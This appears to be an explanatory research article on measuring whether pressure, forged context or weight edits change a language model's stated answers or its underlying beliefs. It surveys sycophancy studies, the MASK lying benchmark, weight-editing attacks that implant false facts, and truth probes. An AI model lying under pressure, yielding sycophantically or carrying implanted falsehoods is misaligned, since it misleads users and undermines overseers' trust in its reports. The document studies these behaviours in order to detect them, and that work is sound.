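# Telling a language model's changed answers from its changed beliefs under social pressure, fake context and weight edits

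## What it means for a model's answer or its belief to change

A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually answers common factual questions correctly, but people can get it to give a false answer by arguing with it, inserting fabricated text into the material it reads, or altering the program itself. The false answer looks the same in each case, and it doesn't show whether the model only outputs the false claim or also reasons, calculates and acts as though the claim were true.

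A model knows, in a thin sense, that Canberra is Australia's capital if it answers the question correctly however it is worded and gets related questions right too. Such a model can be made to answer "Sydney" in at least three ways. A user can insist that the capital is Sydney until the model agrees. The model can read a forged encyclopedia page that names Sydney before it is asked the question. Or an engineer can change some of the model's parameters so that it answers "Sydney" without anyone suggesting it. In each case "Sydney" is the target answer, meaning the false answer that the attack promotes. A reader can't tell from the answer alone which attack produced it, or whether the model would now book a visiting diplomat's flight to Sydney instead of Canberra.

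### Weights, context and activations

The weights are the model's parameters, billions of numbers set during training. In the first phase of training, the model predicts the next token from the opening of a passage, and developers adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Later phases adjust the weights again, often towards responses that human raters prefer. After release, the weights normally stay fixed and are the same for every user.

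The context is the text the model is working from at a given moment: the conversation so far, any instructions from the developer, and any documents or search results it has been given. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a model processes this text. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a chain of computations called layers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network transforms the result. The model then uses the last token's numbers at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Canberra". The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They depend on both the weights and the context, the model computes them anew for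 each text, and researchers can read and overwrite them.

Nothing a user types changes the weights, so a new conversation starts from the same state as the last one. Some assistants also have a memory feature that carries information into new conversations. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, treat this memory as more accumulated context, which seems right where the feature works by saving text and feeding it back in. A fresh context, one with none of the misleading text, therefore has to exclude saved notes as well as the old conversation.

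### Three levels, and what each attack can reach

The stated answer is what the model outputs when someone asks it the question under attack. Here that is the word "Sydney".

The belief in the conversation is what the model treats as true while a given context is present. The evidence for it is the model's reasoning, other answers, actions and activations. For example, a model might agree with a user that Australia's capital is Sydney. If it then plans a trip to Canberra when the same user wants to visit the federal parliament, its stated answer has changed but its belief in the conversation apparently has not.

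A model's stored knowledge is the information its weights lead it to state and use when nothing in the context is misleading, so testing it requires a fresh context.

Several writers draw a similar line between a model's stored knowledge and its beliefs within a conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish changes made by training, which alters the weights, from temporary updates within a single interaction. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish the model level (a set of weights) from the instance level (those weights plus a particular text in the context). The philosopher David Chalmers goes further in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, assigning "quasi-beliefs", a term that avoids claiming a full-blown mind, to virtual entities bound to the memory thread of a conversation rather than to the abstract model. On that view,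 belief within a conversation is the basic case, and stored knowledge is roughly what all conversations start with.

Social pressure works entirely through the context and can be very slight. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed between 4 and 11 per cent of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?", a question that contains no information about the subject. When the user asserted something false, the models changed 15 to 34 per cent, and the rate of reversals from a correct judgement to an incorrect one was 13 to 27.5 per cent. These rates cover only stated answers. They are equally compatible with a model that goes along with the user while the rest of its behaviour still fits the correct answer and with a model that has taken the user's word as evidence. Sycophancy here means moving towards a user's stated view further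 than the support offered for it warrants, so counting reversals also does not show how much of the movement was sycophantic.

Fake context covers forged documents, invented answers from other models or people, false tool results and fabricated conversation history. Like social pressure, it leaves the weights unchanged. A model that has read a forged page about Australia's capital will still answer "Canberra" in a fresh context about as reliably as before. That is evidence that its stored knowledge is intact, but it doesn't show what the model took to be true while the page was in its context. For both social pressure and fake context, the open question is what the model believes during the conversation.

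A weight edit can reach all three levels, but doesn't always. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The editor writes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, here (Australia, capital, Sydney), picks a prompt that expresses it, and updates the weights until the output for that prompt switches from the old object to the new one. Editors hope that related outputs will change where they should and that other outputs will stay the same, but the switch guarantees neither. An edited model might answer "Sydney" to "What is the capital of Australia?" and still place the federal parliament in Canberra, in which case the edit has changed the weights without replacing much of the information stored in them. Other editors train the model further on many generated documents that presuppose the false fact, which gives the change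 more chances to spread.

Geng and colleagues found that a model's stated positions and its actions can change by different amounts. They define a belief shift by comparing the same model with and without the accumulated context, c. For a question x, the distribution of answers goes from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), and they make the same comparison for the model's choice among actions, such as which software tool it calls. After debates with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 had changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions and 40.6 per cent of its actions. For Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet the figures were 24.9 and 40.0 per cent. GPT-5 therefore looks more than twice as easy to move as Claude-4-Sonnet if only stated positions are measured, but about equally easy if only actions are, which is reason enough not to infer one measure from the other. The sizes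 of these shifts may not carry over to factual questions, because moral questions don't have settled answers in the same way.

A model's beliefs also drift during a conversation when nobody is attacking them. Smolin and Wilder gave two models uncertain cases, such as whether a particular player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf. They sampled five separate stretches of reasoning about each case and asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. Answers about an easy fact should vary far less, but a before-and-after comparison still needs several runs without an attack as its baseline. Otherwise, ordinary drift will be mistaken for the effect of the attack.

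### What "belief" can mean without assuming a mind

None of this requires a view on whether language models are conscious. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that most theories of belief don't require a believer to have conscious experience. The exception it discusses is the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account, in which believing something includes being disposed to have certain experiences, as well as to act and think in certain ways.

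Researchers in this area rely most on the account of belief that the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives in *True Believers* (1981). We can predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that a system is a believer if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour, and that believing a particular thing consists in that belief appearing in the most predictive interpretation of the system.

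Dennett uses the example of a lectern to answer the objection that this account would count everything as a believer. One could describe the lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, but this adds no predictive power because everyone could already predict that it would stay put. The case for attributing beliefs to a thermostat is slightly stronger. As a system gains more ways of finding out about the world and acting on it, fewer interpretations fit, so the beliefs attributed to it become more definite.

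Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) adds a test for when such a pattern is real. He prints rows of black and white bars and corrupts them with varying amounts of noise. The pattern is real, he argues, if some description of the dots is shorter than a list of every dot, even if the description has to mention exceptions. In the Canberra case, suppose that after the user insists, the model answers "Sydney" when asked outright, but its answers to twenty indirect questions still fit Canberra. The shortest description of that record is "Canberra, except when this user asks directly". If all twenty have shifted as well, the shortest description is "Sydney". If the answers scatter, there may be no pattern to find. Dennett accepts that when someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there can be no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has, though he adds that when and why this happens is an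 objective fact. Some attacked models will probably end up in that condition, and a test that allows only "believes" or "does not believe" will misdescribe them.

Smolin and Wilder turned the predictive idea into a measurement. They put 16 differently framed questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, games of Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers to a case. For yes-or-no decision j the model of behaviour is

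logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). A higher z always makes "yes" more likely, and α_j and β_j fix where the decision tips and how sharply. The test is whether z, inferred from some of the answers, predicts the rest. For the most capable models it ranked the held-out responses correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Weaker models scored much lower.

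In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other answers combined. This is encouraging for simply asking a model what it believes, but nobody was pushing those models towards a target answer, and the answer to a plain request is the one most likely to change under attack. Weaker models also often required a higher probability to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms. Two answers can therefore conflict because the model converts the same belief into answers differently, so a conflict alone does not prove that a belief has changed.

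Herrmann and Levinstein start with a model's internals instead. They doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs in a language model, partly because the usual ways of eliciting honest beliefs from people, such as paying for accurate forecasts, don't work on a program that cannot receive money. Researchers can, however, inspect every activation. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken the doubt about behaviour for capable models in undisturbed conditions, but much of that doubt returns under social pressure, because the attacker is trying to change the behaviour.

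They propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** A readout of the representation should come out right on facts that the model can be expected to have right, such as the capitals of well-known countries.
- **Coherence.** The readout should treat "Canberra is Australia's capital" and a paraphrase alike, reverse for the negation, and keep working for sentences that combine several claims.
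- **Uniformity.** The same readout should work across subjects, for chemistry as well as for cities.
- **Use.** The model should draw on the representation in producing its output. A researcher can check by altering it. In their illustration, pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood leads the model to recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

No single standard is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined classifiers that other researchers trained on activations to separate true sentences from false ones. Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 once the set included negated sentences. The classifiers had picked up something that coincided with truth in the original data. Accuracy also seems an odd requirement when the aim is to catch a model holding a false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose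 establishing the method on uncontroversial truths first and only then looking for falsehoods. In the Canberra case, this means fitting the readout on facts that nobody has attacked, then applying it to Australia's capital.

### Whether anyone can say what the model should believe

Hase and colleagues raise a harder objection to weight editing, set out as twelve open problems. Their central complaint is that nobody has specified what rational belief revision requires of an edited model. For example, an edit that makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots leaves open whether both are now American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The edit to Sydney is ambiguous in the same way. The government may have moved there last year, or it may have been there from the start while Canberra remained a small town. The right answer to "Where is the federal parliament?" depends on which history is true,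 and the edit does not determine that, so a tester who marks "Canberra" as a failure has assumed one of them without saying so.

Other problems concern the model. What it should conclude from a new fact depends on its background beliefs, which testers seldom check. It may also be less like a single agent than like a simulator of the many authors whose text it learned from, which makes it unclear whose belief the edit was supposed to change. Training on a fixed body of text also may not teach a model how to revise beliefs, so a few more training steps on one sentence may not trigger any such revision. When an edit fails to spread to related beliefs, the cause could therefore be the editing method or the model's limited consistency, or the model may reproduce its training data without keeping its beliefs consistent at all. Hase and colleagues respond by building a small artificial world in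 which they can calculate exactly what an ideal reasoner would conclude. This gives them a clear standard, but it requires using models trained from scratch on that world alone.

Most tests in this field can do without a theory of rational revision. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training, inconsistencies included. It treats this resemblance, called "belief depth", as a matter of degree, and measures how widely the fact spreads, how well it survives challenge and how the activations represent it. The researchers also reduce the many-worlds problem by writing several paragraphs about the world in which the false fact holds, which leaves fewer of its consequences open. Tests of pressure and fake context use a simpler comparison, between the same model with and without the misleading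 text. This comparison can show that an attack changed the stated answer a lot but barely changed the results of independent tests, whose wording, format or channel the attack did not set. The answer-belief gap is the difference between those two changes.

This reply covers whether a belief changed and how deeply, but not whether the model was right to change it. An encyclopedia page is ordinarily decent evidence, so a model should give it some weight. Hase and colleagues note that editing evaluations do not separate cases where a model should defer from cases where it should resist. Calling a model sycophantic requires that distinction, because sycophancy means changing an answer or belief more than the evidence supports.

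### Repair, trust and tampering

The right repair depends on whether the attack changed the model's stated answer, its belief within the conversation, or its weights. If pressure changed only the stated answer, the model still has the correct fact, and the repair needs to change how it responds to disagreement. If the forged page changed the belief in the conversation, a fresh context removes the error, but a lasting repair has to change how the model weighs its sources. A fresh context does not remove an error in the weights. The safest repair then is to restore an earlier copy of the model, if one exists, because Hase and colleagues report from previous work that injecting falsehoods into models is easier than correcting their mistakes. A second edit that only gets the model to output "Canberra" again could be as shallow as the first.

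The distinction also affects how far a user can trust the model's other answers. If the user pressed the model into saying "Sydney" and it agreed only to be polite, the user can probably still rely on the itinerary it draws up next. If the model's belief has changed within the conversation, the itinerary is suspect too, as is every later step that an automated agent takes based on it.

Tampering is mainly a worry for people who download a model from someone else and have no clean copy to compare it with. They would like to be able to detect an implanted falsehood from the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues found that falsehoods contradicting basic world knowledge stayed internally distinguishable from genuine knowledge even after extensive training on false documents, while more plausible ones often came to resemble it. A false capital for Australia would probably be detectable because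 it contradicts so much of a model's training data, but an altered detail in the history of an obscure company would be much harder to find.

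## Testing from angles the attack does not control, and measuring the gap

To find out whether an attack changed anything besides the stated answer, researchers first confirm that the model knew the fact. They then list what the attack controls, choose tests outside that list, and run them with and without the attack.

### Confirming that the model knew the fact

If a model never had a firm answer, an attack that changes its answer has only replaced one guess with another. A single correct answer doesn't rule this out, because a model can get a fact right in one wording and wrong in another. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) therefore keep a question only if the model correctly answers both the original and an independent paraphrase. Of their 1,500 factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, passed this check on 313, and an even smaller DeepSeek model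 passed on 22. The results apply only to facts the model could already produce reliably, which for models of this size excludes most of the questions.

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) check how firmly a model holds an answer. They ask it a question, have it write a passage from memory supporting its answer, then show it the passage and ask again. They drop the item if the two answers differ. The answers that remain are stable but not necessarily true, which is enough for testing whether an attack can change them.

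### Listing what the attack controls

A user who insists that Sydney is Australia's capital controls their own messages and, through them, influences the model's replies. Once the model has replied "You're right, it's Sydney", that reply is in the context too, and the model may give later answers that agree with it to stay consistent. A forged page can affect answers about anything it mentions. If it places the federal parliament in Sydney, a question about parliament mostly tests whether the model read the page.

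Someone who edits a model's weights controls its answer to the targeted question, and usually to close variants of it. Training the model on false documents extends that control to many wordings of the claim and every consequence the documents spell out. An attack that covers more leaves fewer tests that are independent of it.

### Choosing tests from outside the list

Starting a fresh context removes social pressure or a forged page, but it leaves a weight edit in place. Every other test of a weight edit can therefore begin from a fresh context. For social pressure or a forged page, a fresh context is the same as the clean condition, so it shouldn't count towards the measure of belief. Its shift is zero by construction, and averaging it in would understate how much these attacks changed the model's beliefs.

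To test belief within the conversation, researchers have to keep the misleading text in place and change the question. They can save the conversation when the model gives the target answer and run each test on its own copy, so one test can't affect the next. Dutta and colleagues do this in their protocol, Knowledge Answer Divergence, which tracks whether a false answer persists.

A paraphrase is the easiest test to run and often the weakest, since the user's claim or the forged page is still in the context just above it. Asking the model to choose among options tests recognition instead of free recall. Gu and colleagues describe an edited model that gives the new answer, "DC Universe", in free recall but chooses its old answer, "New Gods", when offered both. One version of their test adds an "uncertain" option, which separates indecision from a real preference. A question in another language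 falls outside an edit made with a single English sentence, but it is less independent of a forged English page, because the model can use the page's content when answering in another language.

Questions about a claim's consequences, and tasks that depend on it, are further from the attacked question. A tester might ask where the federal parliament sits, or have the model book a flight for a diplomat who needs to visit the foreign ministry. Both depend on which city the model treats as the capital. As Hase and colleagues' objection implies, the tester must first decide what would follow if the capital were Sydney, and should state that decision. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) measures an AI agent's stance on a topic separately from its behavior. It asks for the stance in one prompt and leaves that prompt out of the coding and web-research tasks that follow. This separation matters because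 a model that has just declared a position may try to act consistently with it. For the coding task, the researchers record how the agent works, such as which intermediate programs it runs, and don't grade the solution.

Some models write out their reasoning before answering, so testers can examine that as well as the answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) classifies the reasoning and the final answer separately, in a two-by-two scheme. Under sustained pressure, however, the reasoning contained both the correct option and the attacker's, so the attacker can still partly influence it. Activations are harder for the attacker to control, because the person typing doesn't choose what a truth probe (a classifier of the kind Herrmann and Levinstein examined) detects.

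The table rates each test by how much of it the attacker sets. The ratings are judgements, and a particular attack can overturn them.

| Test | Social pressure | Fake context | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Shows stored knowledge only | Shows stored knowledge only | Starting point for all the other tests |
| Paraphrase | Weak, as the user's claim is still in view | Weak, as the false text is still in view | Useful if the editor didn't train on that wording |
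| Choice among options | Useful with an "uncertain" option | Useful with an "uncertain" option | Useful, as most edits target free recall |
| Another language | Fairly weak | Fairly weak | Useful after an edit in one language |
| Consequence of the fact | Strong unless the user argued about it | Strong unless the text states it | Strong for single-fact edits, weaker after training on documents |
| Task that uses the fact | Strong | Strong | Strong, with the same exception |
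| Written reasoning | Partly exposed to the attack | Partly exposed to the attack | Useful |
| Activations | Useful with a probe fitted on other facts | Useful with a probe fitted on other facts | Useful, but the edit may disturb the probe |

### Computing the gap

Let w be the target answer, here "Sydney", and let p(w) be the share of repeated runs in which the model gives it. The answer shift on the attacked question is

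A = p(w | attacked) − p(w | clean).

The belief shift is the mean of the same difference over n independent tests:

B = (1/n) · Σᵢ [pᵢ(w | attacked) − pᵢ(w | clean)].

The answer-belief gap is A − B. When a test can't be answered with w itself, the tester counts the response that w implies, such as a flight to Sydney.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester runs the attacked question and four independent tests, each 100 times without the attack and 100 times with it. On the attacked question, the model answers "Sydney" in 2 runs without the attack and 92 with it, so A is 0.90. The count rises from 3 to 13 on a paraphrase, from 6 to 12 on a choice among options, and from 4 to 8 on the location of parliament, and it stays at 0 on the flight booking. These four shifts are 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.00. Their mean, B, is 0.05, so the gap is 0.85. The first row below shows these results, and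 the other rows show results for other models under the same attack.

| Invented case | Paraphrase | Options | Parliament | Flight | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

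In case 1 the model says "Sydney" but still treats Canberra as the capital. In case 2 nearly everything else has changed along with the answer. Cases 3 and 4 have the same gap but little else in common. In case 3 the model names Sydney however the tester asks for the capital, yet sends the diplomat to Canberra every time. This is what we would expect if the attack had changed the words attached to "capital of Australia" but nothing that depends on them. With 100 runs per condition, a shift of about 0.4 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the small differences within case 4 are within sampling error, while the split in case 3 is far too large to be chance.

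Case 4 is still ambiguous. The attack may have fully convinced the model in some conversations and failed in others, or the model may give inconsistent answers within each conversation. If the tester ran all four tests on copies of the same saved conversations, they can tell from the records which happened. Averaging the shifts hides this difference, so a report of the gap should always give the individual shifts as well as the mean.

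The gap can also be negative, with a model's actions changing more than its statements. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had read long political texts, 13.0 per cent of its stated positions and 25.6 per cent of its actions had changed. A tester who looked only at the model's statements would have underestimated the change.

Movements in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) measures pressure's effect both with a signed average, where moves towards the user's position are positive and moves away are negative, and with a measure that counts changes in either direction. If a model's probability for a claim rises by 30 points in half the scenarios and falls by 30 in the other half, the signed average is zero even though the pressure changed every response. For well-known facts, p(w) starts close to zero and can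 barely fall, so cancellation mostly matters for uncertain claims or when a tester asks for probabilities.

### What "clean" has to mean

The formula compares an attacked model with a clean one. The clean conversation should contain neutral text similar in length and form to the attack. For example, if an insistent user adds four turns and the clean conversation contains only the question, the measured difference will include any effect that four extra turns of any kind would have had, as well as the effect of the insistence.

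Guo and Cui take a proposition, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics, and separately vary whether the prompt includes a relevant fact and whether it includes a request from someone with a stake in the decision. As controls, they replace the fact with a cue that points the same way but contains no relevant information, and the request with a message from the same person that favours neither side. They test all four combinations. In 36 scenarios with two models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, they found that broad differences between the models could change with the choice of control, the sampling settings or the response format. Some narrower patterns within a single model were more stable. A claim that one model is more suggestible than another therefore needs the same result from more than one set-up.

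The wording of the attack matters as much. Dutta and colleagues compared their standard contradiction with twelve alternatives that two of them had written independently. On average, the alternatives produced false answers less often, by 13 to 29 percentage points depending on the model. The size of A therefore depends on the wording as well as the model, and so does any gap computed from it.

### What spoils the measure

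A test that shares a channel with the attack inflates B. Suppose the model has just agreed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the tester then asks, "So which city is the capital?" The model will probably answer "Sydney" whatever it would say elsewhere, because it is answering the same person, in the same format, right after its own statement. Counting this answer as independent evidence makes a polite concession look like a change of belief. In a weight-edit study, testing with a paraphrase that was included in the edit's training causes the same error.

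A model's score before editing can differ a lot between test formats. Gu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the answers that their edits were meant to install. It scored 18.1 per cent when it had to write the exact answer unaided, 34.0 when another model graded its answers, and 45.7 under "teacher forcing", where the scorer supplies the earlier tokens of the correct answer and checks whether the model continues them correctly. Someone who compared an unedited score from one format with an edited score from another could therefore find a difference of almost 28 points even if the edit had done nothing.

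Subtracting each test's own baseline, as the formula does, removes most of this problem but still limits how large a shift can be. If a model choosing between two options already picks the target in 40 per cent of clean runs, its shift can't exceed 0.60. An attack that convinced it completely could then produce an A of 0.98, a B of 0.60 and a gap of 0.38, even though the model's answer and belief agree. Dividing each shift by its maximum possible value, 1 − p(w | clean), is one way to correct for this, but the result is noisy when that value is small. Forced choice can also overstate a change. A model that the attack has only confused will pick the target about half the time from two options but hardly ever in free recall, so it will seem deeply changed in the first format and unchanged in the second.

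Guo and Cui don't average across formats at all. They report probabilities, three-way choices and five-level recommendations separately. For the two ordered formats they use

τ(a, b) = Pr(Yₐ ≻ Y_b) − Pr(Y_b ≻ Yₐ),

where Yₐ ≻ Y_b means that the response under condition a lies further towards the target than the response under condition b. With three runs per condition there are nine pairs to compare. Suppose, again with invented responses, that the attacked runs give support, support and uncertain, and the clean runs give oppose, uncertain and oppose. Eight pairs favour the attacked condition and one is a tie, so τ is 8/9, or 0.89. The calculation uses only the order of the categories and doesn't pretend that "uncertain" lies exactly halfway. The cost is that there is no single number for B, which seems worth paying when the tests differ this much.

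Selecting only the items that flipped can create a gap even when the attack has no effect. Suppose that, for each of many obscure facts, the model gives a wrong answer w in 30 per cent of runs, with or without the attack. An experimenter runs each item once in each condition and keeps those where the clean answer was right and the attacked answer was w. On these items A appears to be 1. New runs of an independent test then produce w in 30 per cent of cases in both conditions, so B is 0 and the gap is 1. Using one set of runs to select items and another to compute A removes this error.

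Selection also changes which facts the result describes. Dutta and colleagues checked whether Llama 3.2 3B, after accepting a false answer, returned to the right one with the misleading conversation still in place. It did so in 7 of 41 cases on one group of questions and 21 of 57 on a group selected for the study in a different way. Leaving items unfiltered also has a drawback. The test set in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) keeps items whether or not the model had flipped on them, so it includes facts that the model only weakly believed. The simplest remedy is to report the result with and without the filter.

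Asking a model to say what it really believes doesn't avoid these problems, because the request can itself change the answer. Some of Dutta and colleagues' tests end by telling the model to answer from its own knowledge "disregarding any prior claims". A correct answer then shows that the model can still produce the fact when told to ignore the user, but not that it was relying on the fact before that instruction. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that even asking models for confidence scores made them easier to persuade.

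Instructions can also make models overcorrect. When Guo and Cui told models to resist pressure, the models sometimes followed the user less because they kept their position and sometimes because they moved in the opposite direction. A tester who counts only agreement with the user would mistake the second result for firmness. Guo and Cui's comparison conditions included general advice to be careful, an order never to change position, and a placebo that changed only the prompt's format. A tester using a sincerity prompt needs similar controls and should also give the prompt in the clean condition.

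Grading errors can also create a gap between tests. A DeepSeek model failed eight of Dutta and colleagues' fresh-context questions, but in three of those cases it had given the accepted answer in a full sentence, and the strict grader accepted only a short value. If one test elicits sentences and another elicits single words, such errors won't cancel when the results are compared.

### MASK, a worked measurement

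Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made a large measurement of this general kind in *The MASK Benchmark*. They wanted to separate honesty from accuracy, because a model that knows more facts will look more honest on any test that only checks whether its statements are true. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) contains 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each is built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent.

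The model first receives a pressure prompt, which people wrote to give it a reason to state something false. It may have to speak for a company with something to hide, continue a draft that contains an error, or produce disinformation. In separate conversations, under the plain instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the researchers ask about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions, and if the answers don't fit together they record that the model has no belief. Another model reads every response and extracts the position it takes, if any, and a program compares the positions. When the statement under pressure, S, differs from the neutral answer, B, the example counts as a lie. When B differs from the facts, the model was inaccurate. (This B is an answer and not the belief shift in the formula above.)

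The table gives results for four of the models. "Neither" covers evasive replies and cases where the model had no consistent belief. In the ten-run column, an example counts as a lie if the model lied in any of ten attempts.

| Model | Honest (%) | Lie (%) | Neither (%) | Lie within ten runs (%) | Accurate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
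| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

Accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). The honesty score is 1 minus the lie rate, so evasion and missing beliefs both raise it. The tiny Llama model scored 86.9 per cent, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 73.4, mostly because it seldom had a consistent belief to contradict and seldom took a clear position. When Ren and colleagues left out examples without a belief, the negative correlation between honesty and scale weakened, and they found no correlation on the ten-run measure.

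Newer models do much better, though the improvement isn't uniform. The top scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, are about 96 per cent, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of an Anthropic report, gives 95.4 per cent for the company's Mythos Preview. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports seven new runs in which most models still followed the old downward trend, but two were substantially more honest than it predicts.

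MASK measures how far a model's stated answer moves from a clean baseline, but it doesn't measure belief under pressure. Its lie rate can stand in for the gap between answer and belief only if the pressure leaves the belief unchanged. To make this plausible, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim new evidence or present a well-researched thesis, because these might change the model's mind. Forged documents might do the same, so the method can't be applied to them. A model that reads the forged encyclopedia page and answers "Sydney" has contradicted its neutral answer, but it may have believed the page.

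Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that we can safely assume a model's beliefs stay the same, even under ordinary prompts. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed which model Gemini believed it was. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but a test that compares it with the neutral answer would label it a lie.

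They also found the reverse problem in MASK. In one prompt, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents after a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was and described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When asked about such prompts, the larger and newer Google models mostly judged them unlikely to occur in real use, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. A model that takes the exchange for fiction hasn't changed its belief, but it may not be trying to deceive anyone either. The effect on scores could be large. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a regraded version that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying, and reports dishonesty of 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 per cent for Grok 4.6. These figures can't be compared directly with Grok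 2's 63.0 per cent, because both the models and the grading changed.

Ren and colleagues also questioned GPT-4o inside the attacked conversation. After it had responded to the pressure, they sent a follow-up that tried to take it out of its role and asked whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the study's labels in 83.6 per cent of the cases where it had clearly lied or told the truth, which suggests that the original belief was usually still available, at least in this model. But the follow-up works by removing the pressure, so it has the same weakness as any request for sincerity. The study's labels are also inexact, and matched the researchers' own labels in 86.4 per cent of 150 examples.

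Leaving the pressure in place creates a different problem. Smith and colleagues point out that a model keeping up a lie may also lie when questioned about it, so direct questions in the same context are least reliable when the tester needs them. Giving the model a task partly avoids this problem. A tester could ask the guard in the secret service scenario to draw up a list of documents to move that night, without mentioning the breach. If the model starts with the compromised ones, it is treating the breach as real within the scenario, whatever it told the President. The list can't show whether the model takes the scenario itself to be real.

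## Reading truth judgements from a model's internal activations

A truth probe scores a statement as true or false from the model's activations, not its answers. If the model has agreed that Australia's capital is Sydney, but the probe still scores "The capital of Australia is Canberra" higher than the same statement about Sydney, that is some evidence that the model's belief hasn't changed during the conversation. The strength of this evidence depends on what the probe measures, which is hard to establish.

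### Building a probe

A probe needs statements whose truth nobody disputes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used fixed templates to write simple ones, including 1,496 about which country a city is in, 354 about the meanings of Spanish words and 1,980 of the form "x is larger than y". They chose facts that their models, from Meta's LLaMA-2 family, had very probably learned, so that a probe would not fail just because the model had not learned them.

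The researcher runs each statement through the model and saves the activations at one layer and one token. The token has to come late in the statement, because its activations can't reflect any later words. To find a suitable position, Marks and Tegmark gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:". Then they replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The prediction moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the end of the prompt, where the model was already forming its answer. They interpreted the activations at the end of the statement as holding a judgement about the whole statement. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they read the activations at the full stop, in layer 15.

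Call the saved list of numbers a. The probe computes

p(true) = σ(w·a + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where w is a list of the same length, w·a multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score w·a + b measures how far along it a statement lies.

Once w and b fit the labelled statements, the researcher tests the probe on a different subject. A probe trained only on number comparisons should still tell correct Spanish translations from incorrect ones if it has learned something general. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), Marks and Tegmark's probes did this with 0.97 accuracy on both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. A classifier given only the wording scored 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

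### Two ways to choose the direction

Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The difference-of-class-means method instead computes w directly, by subtracting the mean activation of the false statements from the mean activation of the true ones: w = μ₊ − μ₋.

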